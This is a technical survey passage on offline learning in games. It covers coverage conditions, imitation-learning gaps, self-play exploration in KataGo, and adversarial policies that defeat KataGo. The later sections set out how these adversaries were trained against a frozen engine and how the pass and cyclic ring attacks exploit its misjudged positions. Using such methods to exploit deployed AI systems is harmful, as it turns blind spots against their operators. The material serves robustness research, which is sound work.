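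C · S · (A + B) / ((1 − γ)³ · ε²)

With 100 actions for each player, A + B is 200, while AB is 10,000. They also prove that no algorithm can succeed with substantially fewer samples. Their coefficient C is never larger than C\*, because it caps the numerator of each ratio at 1/(S(A + B)). Situations that come up very often therefore don't have to be as common in the data.

### From tables to function approximation

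Cui and Du's results and those of Yan and colleagues are tabular. They rely on counts of examples for each exact state and pair of actions, so they don't cover states that merely resemble recorded ones.

Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration*, obtained similar results at about the same time for linear function approximation, in which values are weighted sums of known features. Their algorithm also keeps pessimistic estimates for both players. The data must still cover the equilibrium and its unilateral deviations, but coverage is measured in features, so a state can count as covered without appearing in the data. They prove a lower bound that nearly matches their guarantee. Cui and Du say that this bound, unlike the two-game example, does not rule out every condition weaker than unilateral coverage.

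Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023), in *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, allow any class of functions, including neural networks in principle. Their method keeps every function in the class that fits the data well enough, and takes the highest and lowest values these functions give a strategy pair at the start of the game. For each candidate pair, it then computes:

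estimated gap = (highest value of any deviation) − (lowest value of the candidate)

The larger of the two players' amounts is an upper bound on what either could gain by deviating. The method returns the candidate with the smallest bound. This requires searching over whole classes of functions and strategies, so the result shows what can be learned from the data but doesn't give an efficient way to compute it.

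The method can get by with weaker coverage when the game is favourable. Zhang, Bai and Jiang give this example, in which (a₁, b₁) is the equilibrium if the row player wants a high payoff:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| a₂ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| a₃ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose (a₁, b₁) makes up a share p₁ of the data, and each of the four deviations from it makes up a much smaller share p₂. A bound based on unilateral coverage requires about 1/(p₂ε²) examples, enough to estimate every deviation's payoff to within ε. But each deviation lowers the payoff of the player who makes it by 0.25, so a rough estimate is enough to rule it out. Only the equilibrium payoff has to be estimated accurately, so the number of examples needed falls to the larger of 1/p₂ and 1/(p₁ε²).

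With p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, that is 20,000 examples instead of 10 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The data must still contain each deviation a few times. If a deviation were missing from a table, its highest possible value would be the maximum payoff, and the method could not rule it out.

With function approximation, an absent situation can be harmless if the data settles its value indirectly. Two papers from 2026 measure this with a quantity called the D²-divergence:

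D²(x) = max [g(x) − h(x)]² / (average of [g − h]² over the data)

The maximum runs over all pairs of functions g and h in the class. If D²(x) is small, two functions that agree on the data must also nearly agree at x. For example, the training data for the earlier model b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ might have x₁ spread evenly between −1 and 1 and x₂ always 0. If the weights can take any value, D² is 301 at (10, 0), which is far from the data but on the line x₂ = 0, where the data determine the function's values. At (0, 10), D² is infinite because functions that differ only in w₂ agree on all the data.

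This measure is informative only if the class contains the true function. All the guarantees for general function classes need some form of this assumption, which is called realisability. If the true function levels off beyond the data, every straight line that fits the data is wrong at (10, 0), even though D² is finite there. A good coverage coefficient therefore cannot show that a Go network's estimates are right in new positions unless the network's architecture and training also favour the correct rule.

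### Games with a reference policy

Work from 2026 drops the explicit penalties. It changes the game by charging each player for departing from a fixed reference policy, such as the policy that collected the data:

first player's objective = payoff − (1/η) · KL(π₁, ref) + (1/η) · KL(π₂, ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a small η means a large penalty. The second player tries to minimize the same quantity. Such games are now common in training language models on human preferences, where the payoff is the rate at which people prefer one response to another.

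Against a fixed opponent, the first player's best policy multiplies the reference probabilities:

π₁(a) ∝ ref(a) · exp(η · estimated payoff of a)

Suppose the reference policy chooses an action 1% of the time, and the action's estimated payoff is higher than the others' by 1. With η = 1, the player chooses it only 2.7% of the time, so an overestimate does little harm. With η = 10, the player chooses it 99.6% of the time. The reference policy can therefore replace pessimism only when η is small, or for actions that the reference policy never chooses.

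*Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) studies the one-move version, in which the payoffs may also depend on a context such as a user's prompt. Its algorithm fits the payoffs by least squares and solves the regularised game as if the fitted payoffs were correct. Under unilateral coverage, the algorithm's gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of data points, compared with 1/√n for earlier methods.

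The faster rate comes from the curvature that the KL terms add. An error in the payoffs shifts the equilibrium by a proportional amount, but near an optimum, a small shift in a player's policy lowers that player's regularized payoff only in proportion to the square of the shift. The gap thus depends on the squared payoff error, which falls as 1/n. The structure of a zero-sum game also cancels the part of the error that depends on both learned policies. The remaining errors are on unilateral deviations from the equilibrium, so the data does not have to cover the learned pair.

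Both the gap and the coverage condition are defined for the regularised game. So a policy with no gap in that game can still be exploitable in the original game, by an amount that shrinks only as 1/η. Reducing that amount to ε requires η to grow as 1/ε. Because the bound contains a term proportional to η³/n, the number of examples needed then grows as 1/ε⁴, faster than the 1/ε² of the older methods.

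Regularisation also makes the coverage requirement stricter in one respect. The regularised equilibrium gives some probability to every action that has positive probability under the reference policy. In a table of payoffs, every combination of those actions is therefore a unilateral deviation with positive probability, so the data must contain them all.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, extend the 1/n rate to games with H steps. Their theorem has a side condition on η, in which α is the smallest positive probability in the reference policy. As printed, the condition rearranges to:

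η + log(1/α) ≤ 1/(4H²)

The right-hand side is at most 0.25. If the reference policy randomises between two actions, α is at most 0.5, so log(1/α) is at least 0.69. The condition can therefore hold only if the reference policy never randomises, and the KL terms then force the learned policy to copy it. Unless the condition can be relaxed, the multi-step theorem gives no guarantee in any game where the learned policy needs to differ from the reference.

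| Work | Game | Values | How the gap shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and Du | Many steps | Table | 1/√n |
| Yan and colleagues | Many steps, discounted | Table | 1/√n |
| Zhong and colleagues | Many steps | Linear | 1/√n |
| Zhang, Bai and Jiang | Many steps, discounted | General class | 1/√n |
| Zhang, Chen and Jiang | One move, regularised | General class | 1/n |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | Many steps, regularised | General class | 1/n, if the side condition holds |

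### Is unilateral coverage circular?

Unilateral coverage is defined in terms of an equilibrium that the learner has yet to find. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent*, call this the "Curse of the Unknown Optimum". They argue that one would have to know the equilibrium already to tell whether the data is good enough to find it. They consider the condition ill-posed in theory and impossible to verify in practice, especially in games with several players and many equilibria.

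They propose to replace the unknown equilibrium with the known reference policy. The data must then cover all play in which one player takes any actions and the others follow the reference. This condition can be checked. In a one-move game where the reference produced the data and gives every action a probability of at least 1%, the coefficient is at most 100. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) uses the same condition for games in which one player's gain need not be another's loss. Both papers allow general function classes, but only for one-move games.

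This condition adds a factor to the bound to account for the distance between the reference and the policies that the players learn. In the paper on potential games, the factor is exp(η(m − 1)) for m players. With two players, it is 2.7 at η = 1 and about 22,000 at η = 10. The condition is therefore useful mainly when the learned policies stay close to the reference, which means they will also be weak if the reference is weak.

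The circularity objection applies to checking the data in advance, but it does not undermine the theorems. Pessimistic Nash value iteration takes neither the equilibrium nor C\* as input, and it finds a good strategy if the data covers the right deviations. The difference between the high and low values also provides a check after learning, as in the two-game example. This check is valid for a table whatever the coverage, but for a neural network it is only as reliable as the network's error bounds.

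Other researchers have kept the equilibrium-based condition. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) adopts it because uniform coverage is rarely possible in practice. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) adapts it to games where players hold some private information, and considers only deviations to policies in a feasible set. Allowing fewer opponent policies makes the coverage condition easier to meet, but the guarantee then holds only against those policies.

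An algorithm can also check whether the data covers deviations from the strategies it is about to recommend, and decline to answer if it doesn't. Wang, Cao and Tang (2026), in *Rank Without an Oracle*, do this for one-move games with several players, when the probabilities behind the log are known. They first show why declining can be the right response, using an example in which player 1 always chose action 0 in the log. Switching to action 1 would give that player an average of 0.50 in one possible game and 0.55 in another. Any test based on the log will, in at least one of the two games, pick the wrong game at least half the time.

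One method fits several payoff models and computes a joint strategy from each. It then lists every situation that could arise if the players followed one of these strategies or if one player deviated. If any of those situations could never have appeared in the log, or if the error estimates are too wide, the method returns no model. In tests on 384 games with three, five or eight players, it returned a certified answer much less often when coverage was weak.

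## What self-play and expert games leave uncovered

Strong players avoid positions that are bad for them, so their games contain few examples of how to punish an opponent who enters one. A program can copy every recorded move and still lose to an opponent who departs from the recorded games.

### Copying equilibrium play

*Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner whose data contains the states and moves, but not the rewards, from games between two experts playing a Nash equilibrium. Behavioural cloning copies the experts' move frequencies in each recorded state. When the policy is stored as a table, it chooses at random in states missing from the data.

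Let μ_E and ν_E be the experts' strategies, μ̂ and ν̂ the copies, and d(s; μ, ν) the frequency with which μ and ν reach state s. The deviation coefficient is:

C = max [d(s; μ_E, ν) / d(s; μ_E, ν_E)] + max [d(s; μ, ν_E) / d(s; μ_E, ν_E)]

The first maximum runs over all states and over every ν that is a best response to μ̂. The second runs over all states and every μ that is a best response to ν̂. C therefore measures how much more often an exploiting opponent would reach some state than the experts did. Unlike unilateral coverage, it ignores opponents who are not best responses to the copies. With high probability, cloning from N games gives:

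gap ≤ C · 8/(1 − γ)² · √(S · A · log²(2S/δ) / N)

S is the number of states, A is the larger of the two players' action counts, and δ is the accepted probability of failure. Doubling C quadruples the number of games needed for the same guarantee. If an exploiting opponent can reach a state that the experts never visited, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

No other method of learning from such data avoids this problem. In the games that Freihaut and colleagues use to prove it, the experts follow a path on which neither player gains anything. If either player leaves the path, the game enters a gate state where each player has one safe action. If the first player chooses any other action there, the second can punish it with a reward of −1 at every later step. An expert knows the safe action, so leaving the path against one gains nothing, and the recorded games never enter the gate.

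Suppose there are three actions, and three possible games that differ only in which action is safe. The data is the same for all three, so a learner that moves first chooses wrongly two-thirds of the time, averaged over the games. At γ = 0.99, an opponent who knows the game can use these errors to reduce the learner's average total reward by about 65, however many expert games the learner has seen.

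The result holds even if the learner knows the rules for moving between states. Each pair of actions at the gate leads to a different state, and the learner has no reward data for any of these states. The rules it knows specify where a move leads but not who benefits, which matters for the comparison with Go.

### Deviations that would fail against an expert

Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* that it is not enough for the data to cover best responses to the experts, a question the first paper left open. Their counterexample has three states. At the start, the second player chooses between a neutral state and a contest that the first player wins with correct play. An expert second player always chooses the neutral state, so the data contains no examples of the contest.

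In a simplified version, the first player has three replies in the contest, one that earns 1 and two that lose 1. The second player loses 1 by entering the contest against an expert, but earns 1/3 on average against a clone that replies at random. Entering is the best response to the clone, although Freihaut and colleagues call such a deviation irrational because an equilibrium player would punish it.

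The relevant coefficient is therefore the largest C over all policies the learner might produce. Any method that uses only recorded games needs a number of examples at least proportional to this coefficient divided by ε², where ε is the target gap. The number of examples that cloning needs also scales as 1/ε².

The obstacle disappears if the learner can play the game and ask the experts what they would do in the states it reaches. Training then uses states that an exploiting opponent visits, so the result no longer depends on how often the experts visited them. The two papers give three methods, which find these states in different ways:

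| Method | How it finds states to ask about | Expert queries needed | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIL-BRO | An oracle supplies a best response to the current copy | about 1/ε⁴ | 16 times as many |
| MURMAIL | An opponent learns to reach states where copy and expert differ | about 1/ε⁸ | 256 times as many |
| MAIL-WARM | An opponent learns to reach each state it can against the expert | about 1/ε² | 4 times as many |

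MAIL-WARM, from October 2025, needs no oracle, and the second paper proves that no method can improve on its dependence on ε.

### Accurate copies that remain exploitable

Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, ask how much one can infer about exploitability from a measured imitation error. Let ε now be the average difference between the copied and expert move probabilities in states the experts visit. For n players, a small ε guarantees that the copies do nearly as well as the experts when the copies play each other, but not necessarily when they face a new opponent. Even with ε = 0, exploitability can be proportional to 1/(1 − γ), the largest order possible, if the experts left some states unvisited.

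If every expert strategy is dominant, meaning that it is a best response to anything the other players do, the gap is guaranteed to be at most 2nε/(1 − γ)². With two players, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, this bound is 4, while the largest possible gap is 200. In Go, the side that should lose under perfect play generally has no dominant strategy, because its best strategy depends on which mistakes the opponent makes.

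For other games, Bergerault and colleagues add to 2nε a term δ(ε) that measures how far a best response can shift when the other players' behaviour changes by ε. In some games a tiny change reverses the best response, which makes the bound useless. They also prove that, in games where the players' interests need not be opposed, finding the smallest gap compatible with a given imitation error is PPAD-hard, roughly as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general two-player game.

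Generalisation can sometimes replace coverage. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) defines a deviation coefficient over state features, so an unseen state can count as covered if its features resemble those of recorded states. The paper tests cloning on a two-player race on a 3 × 3 grid. With a separate feature for each state and action, or with hand-designed relational features, the clone fitted the data perfectly but remained exploitable. With features learned by a linear neural network, its exploitability gap fell to zero.

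Cloning with ordinary neural networks still failed to remove the gap in tic-tac-toe, while a version that explored and queried a perfect solver succeeded. In Connect Four, Viano and colleagues measured how often the learned first player won:

| Opponent | Cloning | Exploration with expert queries |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response | 0% | 21% |
| Solver with the least noise | 0% | 32% |
| Solver with medium noise | 21% | 81% |
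| Solver with the most noise | 54% | 97% |

The first player can force a win in Connect Four, so 21% is still far from perfect play. But the moves in both training sets were optimal, so the choice of states is the most likely reason for the difference.

### What changes when a program generates its own games

The impossibility proofs assume that the learner never finds out what happens in states the experts don't reach. This assumption doesn't hold for a Go engine that learns by self-play, because the engine can score any game it finishes. With unlimited games and enough exploration, it could try every reply and record who won, so the proofs do not show that self-play must leave an engine exploitable.

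Self-play data nevertheless has similar gaps. It consists of games the current policy plays against itself, with whatever deviations the program deliberately introduces. AlphaZero and KataGo introduce these deviations in several ways.

Before each search, AlphaZero mixes random noise into the network's move probabilities for the current position. KataGo uses the same formula, as Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes:

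P(move) = 0.75 · P_network(move) + 0.25 · noise(move)

The noise comes from a Dirichlet distribution, which concentrates it on a few moves at a time. On an empty 19 × 19 board, about two of the 361 moves typically receive more than a tenth of the noise each, which gives each of them a probability of at least 2.5%. Any particular move receives that much noise in about one search in 170.

Even with the noise, which affects only the first move of the search, a good move can go unnoticed. Wu observed that the search gave such a move no further visits if its first evaluation was poor. KataGo therefore guarantees a move with probability P at least √(2 · P · N) visits once the search has made N visits. For P = 2.5% and N = 600, that is five or six visits. Afterwards KataGo removes the extra visits from the policy target unless the move turns out to be good. If the network misjudges every position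 those few visits reach, the move will still look bad.

In the run that Wu describes, only a quarter of turns used a full search with noise. The other turns used a faster search without noise, so that each game cost less. KataGo also varied its games in other ways:

| Source of variety | How often | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Opening moves drawn from the network's probabilities | About the first 14 moves on average on a full-size board | A full game |
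| An early branch with the best of 3 to 10 random moves | 5% of games, after about 9 moves on average | A full game |
| A branch to an alternative move | 2.5% of positions | One search, and in a quarter of cases one more move |

The short branches are meant to teach the network how to refute moves it would not normally play. But KataGo does not play these branches to the end of the game, so it uses the search's estimated win rate as the value target. If that estimate contains the same error as the network's own evaluation, training on the branch reinforces the error.

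Play varies much less later in the game. Trudeau and Bowling describe AlphaZero as sampling only the first few moves of a game and then playing the most-visited move. In their Connect Four runs, which sampled the first ten moves, the number of different positions per turn grew much more slowly after the tenth. KataGo keeps sampling throughout the game, but late in the game it chooses moves in proportion to roughly the fifth power of their visit counts. A move with an eighth as many visits as the most-visited move is then about 33,000 times less likely to be played.

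These mechanisms produce unusual openings and isolated odd moves, after which both sides play normally. They rarely produce a long plan made of moves the network rates as bad. If a plan needs ten such moves and each has a 1% chance of being played, all ten occur once in 10²⁰ attempts, while KataGo's run had 4.2 million games. This comparison exaggerates the difficulty if many routes lead to the same kind of position, or if most of the moves look normal.

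### How a shared misjudgment can persist

Suppose White can enter a position that wins with good play, but the network values it at −0.9 for White. White also has a safe alternative worth 0. The argument that self-play preserves this error has four premises:

1. Both players use the same network, so the position looks bad for White and equally good for Black.
2. White can avoid the position and does so because of the estimate.
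3. Black cannot bring about the position without White's cooperation.
4. Training on other positions does not correct the estimate.

If all four premises held exactly and there were no exploration, the program would never play the games that would correct its error, so the error would remain. Whether Go engines satisfy these premises is an empirical question. The imitation theorems support the argument only by analogy, because the expert in the three-state example avoids a contest that is actually bad, while White avoids a position that only looks bad.

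In self-play, the same network plays both White and Black, so neither side has knowledge that the other lacks. Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* points out that self-play always pairs opponents of equal strength, which provides a gradual curriculum.

Networks change during training, so a later version may value the position correctly, but replacing one network with another need not remove the error. In Wu's run, a new network had to win at least 100 of 200 test games against the current one before it could generate self-play games. A network can pass this test despite sharing a weakness with the current one. In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu reported that Leela Zero and ELF, two other AlphaZero-type engines, misjudged cyclic groups in the same way as KataGo.

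**Control over the position.** The third premise is the easiest to break. If Black can force the position, Black will enter it because it looks good, and losses to good replies will correct the estimate. This gives two-player learning an advantage over a single agent, which may never test an action it underestimates. But large structures in Go depend on both players' moves, and Black has little reason to seek a position valued at 99% if the alternatives are too.

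Exploration noise will sometimes lead White into the position, but one visit may not correct the network's estimate, because White must also find the winning continuation. If White finds it in only 5% of games and loses the rest, the average result is 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9, which is what the network predicted. More games of the same kind will therefore not correct the estimate, which is accurate for the program's own play even though it is wrong for best play.

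KataGo also keeps fewer training examples from games that look decided. After the losing side's estimated chance of winning has stayed below 5% for five turns, KataGo reduces the search and discards some of the positions, keeping about 28% of them when the estimated chance is 1%. It still plays these games to the end, so the positions it keeps are labeled with the actual result even if the losing side comes back to win.

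Search can break the cycle if the capture is only a few moves away. White's search can then reach the end of the sequence and choose the right move, and training can teach the network to recognise slightly earlier positions. Wu described this process in the thread started by RobertJasiek, after KataGo had begun training on cyclic positions. He reported that the newest network had improved mainly in positions close to the capture, and he expected the learning to "propagate backward" over successive networks. Search alone is less likely to break the cycle when the win lies many moves beyond its reach.

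The fourth premise, that training on other positions does not correct the error, cannot hold in every case, since engines evaluate most new positions well. It is most plausible when a rule learned from familiar positions fails in an unfamiliar one. More training on familiar positions may then strengthen the wrong estimate.

### Training from a position that self-play missed

An experiment with a Go problem shows that an engine can learn much more about a position when training starts there. Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, involves unusual shapes and enormous fights whose outcome can depend on a single liberty. Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu developed KataGo, reports in *Updates and a New Run* that ordinary self-play had left KataGo and other engines almost completely unable to understand the problem.

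KataGo trained for another week on 28 graphics processors, starting from its strongest network. About 70% of the games began from positions in the problem. One in six of these games started from the problem's initial position, and the rest started from later positions in human solutions and KataGo's own preferred lines. The program received no information about which moves were good.

By the end, KataGo had rediscovered most of the surprising tactics humans had found, including one strange move that appeared only in the last few days. It also proposed new moves, and predicted that with them White would win by 2 points, or at least by 1. The best line humans had found gave Black a 3-point win. In some lines KataGo's estimates were still badly wrong, or it needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on what seemed to be the right move.

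The result supports the idea that missing positions were a major obstacle, because the network learned much of what it lacked through self-play once games started from the relevant positions. It does not establish why those positions were missing, since a composed problem is unlikely to arise in ordinary games even if neither player avoids it. Many of KataGo's training games also started from positions that humans had already identified as important, which made discovery easier. Jane Street left open whether training only from the problem's initial position would explore enough to avoid getting stuck.

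## How opponents reach positions that Go engines misjudge

A low average error gives an engine little protection against an opponent who can steer the game.

### Average error and chosen error

Suppose values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and an engine assigns 1 to a type of position whose true value is −1. The squared error is 2² = 4, the largest possible, but if such positions make up 0.1% of the data, they add only 0.001 × 4 = 0.004 to the average squared error. Trudeau and Bowling's 9 × 9 Go programs had average losses between 0.2 and 0.3 on positions from their games, so removing the error would lower an average of that size by less than 2%.

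Suppose the engine plays a weak opponent, losing every game that reaches the position and winning all the others. If the position comes up by chance in one game in 1,000, the engine wins 99.9% of its games, and there is an 82% chance that the position never appears in a 200-game test match. If the opponent can produce the position in 95% of games, the engine wins 5%.

The average weights each position by its share of the data. When an opponent chooses the position, a different measure matters:

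chosen error = the largest V̂(s) − V(s) among positions the opponent can bring about

Here V̂(s) is the engine's estimate and V(s) is the true value, both from the engine's side. The chosen error has no square because its direction matters. Suppose the engine can either play an ordinary move, which it correctly values at 0.6, or enter the unusual position:

| True value of unusual position | Engine's estimate | Engine's choice | Cost of the mistake |
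|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | Enters it | 1.6 |
| 1 | −1 | Plays the ordinary move | 0.4 |

The squared error is 4 in both rows, but an engine that overrates the position may enter it and lose. If the engine underrates the position and avoids it, the opponent gains at most the difference in value between the engine's best line and the one it plays instead.

An engine can choose a losing move even if the overestimate only makes that move look as good as the alternatives. When the engine is far ahead, dozens of moves may have estimates near 99%, including some that lose. Small biases then determine which move it picks, and an opponent can learn them.

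The opponent must also be able to reach the position. Wang and colleagues built a board by hand on which Black can always win by joining its separate columns of stones and then capturing a large white group. When KataGo played itself from there, Black lost 40% of the games. The board looks nothing like one from a real game, so this weakness matters only if an opponent can steer play towards it.

### Training an opponent against a frozen engine

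To find positions that an opponent can reach, Wang and colleagues trained programs to beat a fixed version of KataGo. They call KataGo the victim and the trained programs adversaries. They could run the victim's network on any position but gave the adversaries no access to its weights.

The training resembled AlphaZero's, with two main changes:

- The adversary played the victim instead of a copy of itself, and learned only from positions where it was the adversary's turn.
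- In its search, the adversary used its own network for its own moves and sampled the victim's replies from KataGo's policy head.

The adversary's value head therefore learned the expected result against this particular victim, including the victim's mistakes, and not the result under best play.

Sampling the victim's replies from its policy head ignores its search, and so underestimates a victim that searches. Running the victim's whole search at each simulated reply is more accurate, but it multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits, so the researchers used it only in some tests.

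The adversary started from random weights and would have lost almost every game to a strong KataGo, leaving it little to learn from. It therefore trained against a series of progressively stronger victims, moving on whenever its win rate passed a threshold. In the longer of the two main runs, the series began with an early KataGo network and ended with the strongest one using 131,072 visits per move. The adversary normally used 600 visits, and its network needed about a fiftieth of the computation KataGo's did to evaluate a position.

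### The pass attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search. Without search, the network is roughly as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. Under the computer rules used in these games, an empty area counts for a player only if all the stones bordering it belong to that player. The adversary secured one corner and scattered a few stones through the rest of the board, which KataGo otherwise controlled. Human players would normally agree that these stones were dead and remove them. The computer rules left them on the board, so most of KataGo's territory counted for neither player. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the adversary won with the points from its corner.

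KataGo had trained under several sets of rules, and the rules used in these games were among the most common of them. Its network also receives the rules as an input. Yet it passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move in all 250 games, its value head estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by 135 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

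The adversary's network, though much smaller than KataGo's, estimated the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6%, close to the true rate of 98.8%. A neural network could therefore learn to predict these results. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo failed because these games differed so much from its self-play games.

The researchers then added a hard-coded patch that stopped KataGo from passing until its only remaining legal moves were inside its own secure territory. The adversary lost all 1,600 games against the patched engine. More search also weakened the attack. Even when the adversary simulated the victim's full search, its win rate fell from 88% against a victim using 8 visits to 8% against one using 16.

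### The cyclic attack

Training a second adversary against the patched engine took much longer and used about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. In the discussion of *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, one of the researchers recalls that the team considered cancelling the run. They left it going because they had idle processors, and a few days later the win rate jumped.

The resulting strategy captures a ring of KataGo's stones. In the game where White's move 189 made the ring's capture inevitable, the adversary began placing a small, seemingly dead group in one quarter of the board at move 20. It played most of its other stones near the edges, which left the centre to KataGo. KataGo's stones around the small group eventually formed a ring. From move 74, the adversary used its apparently dead stones to help surround the ring from outside, over more than 100 moves.

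| Victim's visits per move | Passing patch | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | Yes | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | No | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | No | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | No | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, one move can take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The rates at one and ten million visits are less certain than the others. With only 50 games, 72% is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 84%, so the difference between them could be chance.

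The adversary usually won or lost by a large margin. The sample games on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, include wins by between 89 and 168 points against an engine searching with ten million visits, and losses by 128 and 283 points. An adversary that gives up most of the board to build a trap has little left if the trap fails.

The adversary is also a poor Go player, so general skill cannot explain its wins against KataGo, which beats professionals. One of the researchers, a novice, beat the adversary by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. In more than 2,300 games against the public on the online server KGS, it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice level. It may have lost a few of its games against humans because it still simulated its opponent as KataGo.

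Wang and colleagues tried simple programs that played random moves, circled the edge of the board or mirrored the opponent's moves. Random moves near the edge won 45% of games against the unpatched engine when the engine played Black without search. None of the programs worked well against the patched engine, although all of them produced unusual positions. To beat it, the adversary had to find a particular kind of unusual position that KataGo overrated.

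Kellin Pelrine, an expert player who co-wrote the paper, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, and beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. He also beat the KGS bot after giving it a nine-stone head start. A professional given that head start would almost never lose to anyone.

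His approach had three steps:

1. Place a small group and lure the engine into surrounding it, so that the engine's stones form a ring.
2. Surround the ring from outside.
3. Make the capture certain before the engine defends.

While setting up the capture, the player also had to keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game. A person could apply the method in new games, which suggests that the weakness covers a broad class of positions and not just a few memorised sequences.

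### The victim's estimates during an attack

Wang and colleagues used cross-entropy loss to measure how well the victim's win estimates predicted the final result. An estimate of 50% always gives a loss of 0.69, while an estimate of 99% for the side that goes on to lose gives 4.6. In games that the adversary won against a victim using 4,096 visits, this loss stayed high for most of the game and approached the level of ordinary self-play only 40 to 50 moves before the end.

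The change was not always a single collapse. *Adversarial policies in Go* gives the victim's estimates for one game in which the adversary captured the ring at move 273:

| Move | Victim's estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | Below 1% |
| 254 | Above 99% |
| 266 | Below 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | Below 1% |

The adversary's estimates changed more slowly and were less extreme. The victim's swings may partly reflect real changes in the position. An experienced player in the discussion of *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* observes that the adversary often reaches a winning position and then blunders it away several times before winning. The swings also happened during a ko fight, in which players make threats elsewhere before retaking a stone. These exchanges delay the capture, so they could have moved it beyond the depth of the search and then back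 within it.

A high estimate is correct as a minimax value until the victim's last chance to save the ring, as in the game with move 189. To find out how late that chance comes, an expert examined 25 games that the adversary won against a victim using 1,600 visits and 25 that it won against one using ten million. After the last chance, the capture took an average of 6.4 moves in the first set and 8.4 in the second. The count assumed the fastest capture but included delaying moves that the victim actually played.

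The estimate is therefore wrong as a minimax value for only a few moves, but these include the victim's last chance to save the ring. At that point, the victim has to compare a move that saves the ring with moves that lose it, and it overrates the positions after the losing moves.

### What deeper search repairs

Search can correct such an error if it reaches the capture. The amount of search needed depends on how many moves the capture takes and on the probability KataGo's policy head assigns to those moves.

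At the opponent's simulated turns, the search favours moves that look good for the opponent. If the network considers the ring safe after every move, they all look about equally bad. The search then divides its visits roughly in proportion to the policy head's probabilities. Suppose the capture requires several attacking moves, each with a probability of 10%, and the victim's replies are the expected ones:

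| Attacking moves needed | Visits before the search first reaches the capture, on average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100 |
| 4 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 1 million |
| 8 | 100 million |

Until the search finds the capture, every position it evaluates contains the misjudged ring, so averaging the evaluations does not help. Afterwards, the last attacking move looks much better than its alternatives and receives most of the later visits from that position. The correction then spreads back towards the current position, one move at a time.

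Wang and colleagues tested this kind of repair on games that an earlier version of the adversary had won against a victim using 1,600 visits. In each game, they found the victim's last chance to avoid losing and searched that position again with more visits. One set had ten positions, and the other had six in which the ring was only three moves from capture.

| Visits | Correct first choice, ten positions | Correct first choice, six short traps |
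|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

The zeros in the first row result from selecting only games that the victim had lost. The improvement in the rows below shows that search corrects many of the errors. The last of the six short traps needed between 1 million and 2.5 million visits, so even a trap three moves deep can require a lot of computation if the search gives the key moves few visits.

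The researchers then took five positions from games that the final adversary had won against KataGo when it searched with a million visits. With a billion visits, about 100 times as much search as engines typically use in computer tournaments, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five.

The adversary adapted as its victims used more search. After about 220 million training steps, it was winning by surrounding large groups with stones that KataGo could have captured immediately. KataGo could usually have saved its group until the move before the capture. This tactic worked against victims without search but almost never against victims using 4,096 visits. The adversary later switched mainly to rings, but it did not regularly set traps long enough to beat victims with more search until near the end of training, at around 500 million steps.

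Later attacks also vary in how well they survive search, as *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports:

| Attack | Win rate at lower search | Win rate at higher search |
|---|---|---|
| Large ring, against KataGo from May 2024 | 75% at 4,096 visits | 56% at 65,536 |
| Another ring attack, against KataGo from December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 |
| Long ring with many stones one move from capture, against an engine trained on earlier attacks | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 |

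In the last of these attacks, the victim's decisive mistake is filling its own group's last liberty. The opponent can punish this immediately, which is probably why a search of a few thousand visits is usually enough to avoid it.

The same paper compares how much extra search helps an engine against an attacker with how much it helps in ordinary play, measured against a copy of the engine whose search stays fixed. Against the strongest attackers, every defended engine improved more slowly with extra search than it did against the copy.

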